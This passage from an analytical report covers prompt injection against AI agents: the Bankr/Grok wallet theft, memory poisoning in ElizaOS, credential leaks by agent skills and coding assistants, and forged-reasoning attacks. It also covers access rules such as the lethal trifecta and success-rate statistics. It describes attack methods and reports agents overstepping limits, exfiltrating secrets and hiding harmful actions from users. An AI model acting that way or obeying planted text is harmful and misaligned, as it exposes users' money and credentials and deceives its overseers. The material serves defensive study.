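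The theory would also need some further fault to explain how the attacker's orders reached 14 wallets. Bankr matches an order to the wallet of the account that posted it, so a post from Grok should not authorise payments from anyone else's wallet. Bankr had also responded to the earlier theft with a stricter block on Grok.

A leak of private keys would explain the breach more simply. The thief took the ether from a wallet tied to tech entrepreneur Austen Allred's project, Kelly Claude AI assistant, but left his memecoins. Bitcoinist reports that Allred found no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had reached the keys some other way. Halborn, another security firm, has suggested a fault in the custody of the keys. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026) lists Bankr's $170,000 loss among that month's thefts through compromised keys,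 but gives no evidence for the classification.

Bankr's advice to victims also fits this explanation. It told them to abandon the affected wallets, generate new seed phrases (the lists of words from which wallet software derives private keys) on clean devices, and scan their computers for malware. A new wallet protects against a copied key but does much less against borrowed authority. However, a company that doesn't yet know the cause might give the same advice to be safe, and Allred's observation covers only one of the 14 wallets.

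Bankr does not appear to have published a post-mortem, so the cause is still unknown. The evidence points weakly to stolen keys. Bankr's logs could probably settle the question, because they should show whether its own system requested each signature and, if so, which order it was carrying out. If the attacker signed with copied keys, this was credential extraction, and the theft may not have involved an agent.

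### Planted memories in ElizaOS agents

None of the reports on the 14 wallets identifies a post that ordered the payments. That alone would not rule out prompt injection, because planted text can take effect later and on another platform. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade crypto and use social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, which sends payment requests to a plug-in that uses the key. The attacks therefore used the agent's authority to make payments, without extracting a key.

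The team connected an agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet. When a reply on X contained an instruction to send 0.001 ETH to another address, the agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. The team then marked text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it, which stopped this simple attack. The protection failed when the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS stored past transactions in its memory and gave them to the model, so the attacker's request looked consistent with what the agent had done before.

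ElizaOS shared that memory across users, sessions and platforms. On Discord, a chat service, the attacker sent a message containing forged conversation history, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked the same agent for a transfer, ElizaOS retrieved the forged history, and the agent sent the payment to the attacker's address. This test used a test network, so nobody lost money.

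Unlike in the case of Grok's wallet, the user here was entitled to order the payment, so checking who ordered it would not have helped. The attacker changed only the destination, and the user would have found nothing suspicious in his own conversation.

Patlan and colleagues got the same kind of result by writing a false instruction directly into an agent's database. An attacker would need access to the operator's storage to do this, so an investigator would have to treat the attack as involving both a break-in and hostile text, much like the AIXBT incident as its operator described it.

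To measure the effect, the team built a benchmark, CrAIBench, with 135 multi-step crypto tasks and 564 planted instructions. They placed the same core instructions either in material that the agent retrieved with its tools or in its memory, and tried three sets of standing instructions. All three marked retrieved text as data. The "secure" set added warnings about risky instructions, and the "confirmation" set told the agent to get the user's approval before any transaction. For the 78 trading tasks, two of the four models gave these results:

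| Model and standing instructions | Attack success rate, text in retrieved material | Attack success rate, text in memory | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 75.1% | 96.2% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, secure | 21.9% | 74.3% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4.1% | 43.9% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 0.8% | 73.9% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, secure | 0.3% | 56.9% | 73 of 78 |
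| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 0.2% | 35.9% | 61 of 78 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model in the test, almost always resisted instructions in retrieved material, but the same instructions succeeded in more than half the trials when they came from its memory. Asking for confirmation helped both models, but GPT-4o then finished few of its ordinary tasks, probably because the test had no user to give approval.

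The researchers planted the false memories themselves, so these rates measure the effect of a poisoned memory once it exists, not how often an attacker could create one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how often newer ones would fail. The shared memory is part of the software's design, though, and a better model would not remove it.

Additional training on examples of the attack worked much better than warnings. It cut the attack's success rate against a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the team tested this only on single-step tasks, with attacks similar to those in the training data, and an attacker who knew about the training might find other attacks that work.

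They also suggest a fixed list of approved recipients, which would have blocked the redirected payment regardless of what the agent remembered. The list would be inconvenient for people who often pay new addresses, and an attacker who could edit it could bypass the protection.

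## What an agent can reach, and why its access sets the damage

ElizaOS kept private keys away from its model, so planted text could redirect a payment but could not reveal a key. Many agents lack that separation. They run on their user's computer with the user's permissions and can open most of the files the user can. An attacker's gain then depends on which secrets the agent can reach and what each one lets the attacker do.

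### Where secrets sit

A developer may write a key into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window), or a user may paste one into the chat. The key then stays in the context window, where the model can read it.

More often, the secret is somewhere on the machine. Programmers keep keys out of their source code by storing them in a configuration file or as environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. An agent that can run commands can print all of these variables at once, which puts them in its context window. Blocking one tool may not protect the keys. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding program. The file-reading tools would not open a file of keys, so the model tried the command line instead.

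Add-ons such as skills extend an agent's reach. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a task, such as fetching weather forecasts. On many systems it runs with all the permissions of the agent's own program, so a weather skill can read cloud keys it doesn't need. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and picked out 3,156 that handled credentials in suspicious ways. They ran each one with fake keys, three times on ordinary material and three times on material with a planted instruction. After manual review, they confirmed leaks in 520 skills, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

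Leftover debugging code caused 1,007 of the 1,371 careless leaks. A programmer prints a token while testing a script and forgets to delete the line. In ordinary software the token would appear on a screen or in a log, but agent software captures what a script prints and adds it to the context window. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token, and the researchers confirmed the leak with an indirect prompt injection.

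In 237 of the careless skills, the keys leaked in at least one run with planted text and in at most one without it. Chen and colleagues also write that 89.6% of the affected skills leak in normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 237 unless "normal" includes reading planted text. Their definition of a leak covers any channel the skill's purpose does not require, so many of these cases are exposures that no thief has used.

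Tool settings can hold secrets too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs most commands, but a user can tell it not to ask again. According to Lakera, a security firm, Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Settings for Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections can also expose credentials, since SecurityBrief reports that the documentation for MCP servers often recommends putting credentials directly in them. UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found developers letting the agent download from the web and delete files without asking.

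An agent that works through its owner's browser can use the owner's session cookies on every site where the owner is logged in. It doesn't have to read the cookies, because the browser attaches them to each request.

Agents also write secrets down. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found them in published chat transcripts, agents' memory files and handoff notes.

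### A leak without an attacker

In November 2026, Udinmwen's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reported on a coding assistant that had read whole configuration files during routine work. According to the Norwegian edition, TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»: En KI-agent tilsto sin egen datalekkasje*, a quality engineer had asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the internal personnel system and a login for a business intelligence service.

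In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant opened the whole file when it needed only one entry, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it later encountered a new copy of the project that lacked the file, it fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards, it acknowledged the leak and advised the engineer to replace the credentials.

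The story comes from NordLayer, whose monitoring product AI Scout caught the leak, and TechRadar does not name the company where it happened. But Chen and colleagues' results make it easy to believe. Nobody had to trick the assistant into collecting the passwords. Proposed software changes are also text that other people write, so an attacker who planted an instruction in one might have found the passwords already in the context window and would only have had to get them out.

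### One key in five stages

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Introduction happens, for example, when a developer pastes a payment service's API key into the chat with a coding agent so that the agent can connect his shop's website to the service.

The key starts to spread at once. The first copy is in the agent's context window, and the chat software saves a second in the conversation history. The agent writes a third into a script, and when it runs the script, the harness records a fourth in a log. The payment service rejects the first request with an error message that repeats the key, which makes a fifth. Before finishing, the agent saves a sixth in a memory note on how to connect. Kenney and colleagues list these six kinds of place. A real session might leave the key in only two or three of them,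 or produce many more copies if the script goes into a shared repository.

The six copies of the key have caused no harm so far. The trigger may be a planted instruction to hand over the key, or an ordinary mistake such as publishing the script. At the execution stage, someone uses the key, and its permissions determine whether they can only view payments or also issue refunds to themselves. At the persistence stage, the thief can still use the key months later. Revoking the key makes all six copies useless, whereas deleting the conversation removes perhaps two of them.

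Credential extraction involves the full chain, while borrowed authority needs only a trigger and execution. Kenney and colleagues argue that the credential vault they tested, their company's own, eliminates the first two stages, so it helps much less against borrowed authority. On their scale, where 25 is the worst score, the vault lowers the risk of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but that of a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, and they have a commercial interest in the vault, although the smaller reduction does little to promote it.

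### Counts of exposed secrets

Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measure. GitGuardian, which sells software that detects secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) contained 28.6 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. That total covers all software. The more relevant figure for agents is the 24,008 different secrets it found in MCP configuration files. Of those, 8.8%, or about 2,100, were confirmed valid when GitGuardian detected them, according to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, a summary from another vendor.

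Apiiro searched GitHub for the settings file in which Claude Code stores approved commands. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) gives the results of Lakera's search for the same file in packages on npm, a public registry from which programmers download code. Both companies sell security products, but academic work provides some check on vendors' claims. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services, based on patterns in their public code.

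| Measured by | Searched | With an exposed secret | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, in iTnews | 104,185 Claude Code settings files on GitHub | 1,122 files (1.1%) | Not tested |
| Lakera, in TechTalks | 428 Claude Code settings files on npm | 33 files (7.7%) | Reported as live |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 agent skills | 520 skills (3.1%) | Leaks tested with fake keys |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Public code of MCP servers | 99 servers (0.69%) | Not tested; a few appeared live |

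The vendors' shares are not far higher than the academic ones, although the four searches looked in different places. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), an analysis of 10,655 MCP servers, also found leaked bearer tokens and API keys, and called privacy leakage widespread.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed part of Apiiro's finding. He said that Claude Code tells Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the settings file, so people must have added the published copies by hand. According to Cybernews, Apiiro replied that this rule isn't copied with the project to another machine. Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the settings file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories where the file exposed a real secret, which makes it hard to blame only careless users. Scanning doesn't solve the problem either, because two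 widely used scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files.

These searches all cover published material, but an agent also reads unpublished material. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. It also examined machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, malicious software that collected secrets, and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. Automated build systems made up 59% of these machines, although GitGuardian presents the result as an answer to how many secrets a typical developer's workstation holds. The result is still probably the best available indication of what an agent with access to files could find.

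### What determines the damage

Some secrets are worth far more to a thief than others, which a count doesn't show. The damage depends on what the credential permits, how long it works, whether the owner can undo what a thief does with it, and what other credentials it gives access to. The terms below are typical but vary by service.

| | Read-only calendar access token | Package-publishing access token | Wallet's private key |
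|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | See events, change nothing | Release software under the owner's name | Move everything in the wallet |
| Lifetime | Often about an hour, longer if the refresh token leaks too | Until it expires or the owner revokes it, which may take months | Permanent |
| Can the owner undo the damage? | There is nothing to repair, but the thief keeps what he read | He can withdraw the release, but not from computers that have already run it | No, unless the recipient returns the money |
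| Further credentials | Usually none, apart from a meeting link or a password in an event's notes | Potentially those on every computer that installs the release | Usually none |

The calendar token is the least dangerous of the three in nearly every respect, but the other two are harder to rank. A thief with the wallet key can empty the wallet in a single transaction, but can't take more than it holds. The publishing token can't move money, but a thief can use it to publish a malicious release that runs on other people's machines and can collect their credentials, perhaps including more publishing tokens. Passwork's summary of Shai-Hulud 2 reports 294,842 secret occurrences on 6,943 machines, or about 42 per machine.

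"Read-only" is a poor guide to what a credential opens, since read access to a mailbox includes any password-reset messages that arrive there.

A credential's lifetime matters because owners are slow to replace exposed credentials. Of the valid secrets GitGuardian detected in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. GitGuardian says companies avoid replacing them for fear of breaking running systems. Deleting an exposed key may also leave copies behind. Chen and colleagues found keys in more than 50 independent copies of projects after the original developers had deleted them.

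Where a limit is enforced also matters. Under Bankr's later default limit of $500 a day, removing $174,000 would have taken 348 days, long enough for somebody to notice. But if Bankr's software enforces the limit, a thief who copies the private key can avoid it by signing transactions without going through Bankr. A limit that the issuer builds into the credential, such as a read-only scope, still applies after the credential is stolen.

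Users can run into the same distinction by accident. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection seemed to keep an employee's assistant out of internal documents. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted one route, but the employee could still issue a credential that opened another. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

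### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules help developers spot dangerous combinations of access before an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the attacker has nothing worth stealing, no way to give the instruction, or no way to receive the data. The mail assistant has all three by design, since anyone can email it and it can read and send mail.

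Willison aims the advice at users because they often create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers. Each supplier may have secured its own product without knowing what the user will connect to it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar policy for Chromium, the software behind Google's browser. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

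- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta applies the rule to an email agent. The developer can remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real mail. To restrict C, the developer can let the agent write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent may also change which of these properties it has during a session. It could browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication is turned off.

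The theft from Grok's wallet is a hard case for both rules. The attacker needed no private data, because a wallet's address and balance are public on the blockchain, and no secret left the system. Strictly read, the trifecta did not cover this attack. That does not make the list wrong, since Willison offers it as a warning about data theft. But a developer who used it as a general safety test could have approved a design that lost at least $150,000.

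Meta's broader wording works better. If a wallet is a sensitive system, Bankr's agent had all three properties, and the rule required a person or some other reliable check to approve the payment. A developer who thinks B is mainly about data could miss this and conclude that the agent had only A and C. The original diagram would have reassured him, because it labelled every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data or systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

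One way to fix the rule is to count any power to spend, delete or publish as access to a sensitive system. B and C are then largely the same for an agent that handles money, so the rule becomes stricter. Under this version, an agent that reads strangers' text should not make payments without supervision, a requirement that Bankr would have failed.

It might not have caught the problem if a developer had checked each program separately. Grok read strangers' posts and published replies but had no access to the wallet's key, so it had A and C. Bankr could treat an order from a wallet's own account as trustworthy, which would leave it with B and C. Each program passes on its own, but together they have all three properties. To avoid this mistake, a developer has to treat the output of any model that reads untrusted text as untrusted too.

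Memory creates a similar gap, because an agent could satisfy the rule in every session and still carry an attacker's instruction from one to the next. Meta counts properties within a session and describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. In the ElizaOS tests, text planted on Discord redirected a payment that a user later requested on X.

For agents that need all three properties, Meta mainly relies on human approval, but it warns that users may confirm without looking. Anthropic tested whether they do by replacing one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6% refused it, Willison reports. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative, but other companies have reason to worry about the result too.

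### The case for wide access

An agent is useful largely because of what it can reach. If the mail assistant cannot read mail from strangers, its owner has to sort that mail, and if it cannot send anything, he has to finish every exchange. Willison, a persistent critic of these designs, wrote in 2025 that he gets "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, but worries about the risk. OpenClaw was awkward to set up, yet it attracted more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, within two months.

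Companies that propose restrictions acknowledge that they make agents less useful. Meta says that its rule doesn't fit some uses that people want, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode suits people at elevated risk and sacrifices some functionality.

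A more ambitious reply is that better defences can make wide access safe. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. This mode blocks actions it classes as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 indirect prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals data.

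An agent that blocks every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, that is 0.4%. The 720 attempts shared 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent, and counting scenarios instead gives about 4%. Even at 0.4%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk might be reasonable to accept for an agent with a read-only calendar token, but probably not for one with a full wallet.

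Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful only if the task requires that access, and agents often have more than they need. The coding assistant in NordLayer's first case needed one access token to review the changes. It also got the production passwords because somebody had stored them in the same file, and moving them elsewhere would not have made the review any harder. For coding agents, Willison recommends that any credentials they can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little. A mail assistant can't use a substitute account in this way because it has to work on the real inbox.

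## Why models obey planted text, and how often

An attacker can take only what the agent can access, and only if the model follows his planted text. Recent models ignore most planted instructions. How often they obey one depends on the attacker's skill and how many tries he gets, so a success rate means little without a description of the test.

### One sequence of text

A language model reads its context window as one long sequence. The harness adds markers to show which parts are the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, tool results, and the model's own earlier output. Researchers call these categories roles. Developers also intend roles to set priority, so that the model ranks the standing instructions above the user's request and treats tool results as information rather than commands.

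The markers are part of the sequence too. A language model has no separate channel for data like the one that protects databases from SQL injection. It processes the markers, the owner's request and a stranger's email in the same calculation, which produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training makes the model likely to treat the email as information rather than as instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

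*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes roles as a formatting trick that gradually took on more functions. Early users typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" so that a model would answer a question instead of following it with another question. Developers later replaced these labels with markers that only the software inserts, and added roles as they needed them. An attacker who can't insert real markers can still write text that resembles what usually appears between them.

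A blanket rule against following instructions in emails would not work either, because the owner wants some of them followed. If the owner asks the mail assistant to deal with the morning's messages, and the colleague writes that lunch has to move to Friday, the assistant should change the calendar. The model has to judge which emailed requests the owner would want it to act on, and an attacker can word his request to look like one of those.

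### The role-confusion study

Ye and his co-authors hypothesise that models identify the source of a text mainly from how it sounds, and much less from the markers. If so, a model would give a command in a web page the user's authority if it read like something a user would write. They contrast two ways a model could resist such a command. It could register that the text came from a tool, which would protect it against any wording, or it could recognise an attack familiar from its training, which would leave it exposed to unfamiliar ones.

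To test this, they gave an agent a tool for running commands on a computer, put a file of secrets in its workspace, and asked it to summarise a web page. They took 100 Wikipedia pages and made two altered versions of each. One version contained a hidden command, worded as if the user had written it, to find the secrets file and upload it to an outside server. The other added a paragraph of forged reasoning after the command. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the forged paragraph copied that style and concluded that the upload was allowed. In the transcript they published, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

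The attacker had one try per page and could not revise the text after seeing a reply. The plain command succeeded in 0–2% of cases for every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, for which the rate was 26%. Forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70% for all the models. These figures count any attempt to send the file, whether or not the upload worked.

The researchers also tried forged reasoning in ordinary chats, with 313 harmful requests that the models would normally refuse.

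| Test | Models | Without forged reasoning | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reading a web page | gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 56–70% |
| Agent reading a web page | The other models | 0–2% | 56–70% |
| Harmful requests in chat | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | Above 80% |
| Harmful requests in chat | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 0–4% | 17–52% |

All of these models come from OpenAI. The attack also worked on three models from other developers, with success rates of 74% to 92%.

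The forged paragraph's style mattered far more than its content. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones, which suggests that the model was not weighing the paragraph as a stranger's argument. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

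The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on identical passages placed inside different markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations. When they put reasoning-style text inside the user's markers, the probe gave an 85% probability that it was the model's own reasoning and only 2% that it came from the user. User-style text inside tool markers, as in a typical attack on an agent, still registered as 76–88% user text across four models.

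The probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers wrapped the same upload command in 212 framings, some of which said that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 2% among the attempts that the probe scored lowest as user text and 70% among those it scored highest.

The rewriting test is good evidence that style influences the model, because the argument stayed the same. The probes are weaker evidence that the markers hardly matter, because each probe finds only one pattern in the activations. A model might also store the text's true source in another form and sometimes use it. The team probed only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most of the models in the attack tests date from 2025. The 56–70% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models, especially since the researchers expect developers to train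 against forged reasoning now that they know about it. The researchers argue that such training teaches models to recognize one more attack without fixing the underlying cause.

### Disguised instructions

A filter in front of an agent may compare incoming text with known attacks or pass it to a smaller model trained to spot them. Both methods check the text as written, so if an attacker encodes an instruction or writes it in a less common language, the filter may find nothing suspicious. The larger model behind the filter can still decode or translate the text and act on it. A single model can have a similar weakness if it has learned to refuse a request in plain English but has seen few encoded examples. Decoding also puts the instruction into the model's own output, as when Grok published its translation of the coded post. A filter that checks only incoming text won't catch it there.

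However, disguising an attack makes it less reliable. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in a blog post, as white text on a white background, for an agent to fetch a secret from a company's records and send it out. They used 89 attack templates in 12 versions each, including the original, one in Hindi and one in binary. They tested each model once on each version.

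The undisguised originals succeeded most often, in a little over 12% of cases across all models, and success fell as the disguise changed the text more. Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits, had worked well in earlier studies but mostly failed in this test, and no model could decode the binary version. The test had no filter to evade, so disguising the text had no benefit. A disguise makes sense for an attacker who expects a filter to block the plain version and thinks the model can still read the disguised one.

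### Orders passed between agents

Text can also gain authority when one agent passes it to another. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which several agents share a task and each agent's message is received by the next as an instruction.

Suppose one agent reads web pages and a second books travel on its advice. A sentence planted on a web page reaches the first agent inside a tool result, which has the lowest rank. If the first agent repeats the sentence in its summary, the second receives it as a message from another agent, which it is supposed to act on. The attacker has not forged a marker or contacted the second agent directly. Bankr received Grok's post in much the same way, except that the two programs belonged to different companies.

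An and colleagues built 1,356 test cases for six multi-agent systems, with one compromised agent in each, and found them highly vulnerable. They used GPT-4o and other older models, so their general findings are more useful than their attack success rates. An attack that nearly always worked on one set of agents could mostly fail on another set connected in the same way, because the agents' roles differed. The researchers also used a program to search for effective attacks. It often found text that demanded a fixed output format or addressed later agents, which probably helps the instruction survive being summarised. Some defences designed for simpler systems made the attacks more successful.

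### Success rates in a public competition

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection in 2026 is a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, and sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, for prizes totalling $40,000. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

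In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a software project, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action related to its task. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent checking for urgent mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened.

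Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. They read the agent's reply after each try and could revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Real attackers seldom know this much, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single response from the agent.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded at least once in all 37 scored scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 of them against Opus 4.5.

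These rates understate how often an attack works for someone who doesn't mind being noticed, because they count an attempt as a failure if the model's reply gives something away. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those counted as failures only for that reason. Opus 4.5 hid the action in 23.7% of the cases where it took it, which implies that it acted in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. The higher figures are the relevant ones for theft from a crypto wallet, because the owner can't reverse the payment after reading about it.

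The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and with small changes it succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the competition, which fits the role-confusion study.

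How models rank for vulnerability can change from one test to another. Grok 4 was the most vulnerable model in Rall and colleagues' test, where 72.4% of attacks on it succeeded, against 29.1% for the next worst. But Dziemian and colleagues place it among the more resistant models.

### Developers' figures for newer models

The competition used models from 2025, and developers have since published results for newer ones. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for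 AI testing. The attacker therefore seems to use prepared attacks rather than write new ones in response to the model.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so 2.87% succeeded.

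Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker that covers models from several developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant within 15 attacks, followed closely by Anthropic's models. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

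| Model | Tested by | Attempts allowed | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models from 2025 | Gray Swan's competition | Repeated | Yes, people saw each reply | 0.5–8.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 and 15 | Apparently not | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Average over attacks | Trained attacker; unclear whether it revised attacks | 3.77% |
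| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Average over attacks | Unclear | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Unclear | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Unclear | 94.3% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's, because Anthropic uses different attacks and counts a success if any of 15 attempts works. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which put its own model first. The tracker gives some independent support for rates of around 2% within 15 attacks, at least for the best models.

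How often prompt injection succeeds also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's main model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

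Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, which adds safeguards around the model, so it may not carry over to a browser agent that another company builds on Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and the same caution applies to these browser tests.

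### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded against Anthropic in 1% of attempts, and describes this as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

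| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 0.69/p attempts. That is about 69 attempts when p is 1% and about 350 when it is 0.2%, and sending 350 emails costs almost nothing.

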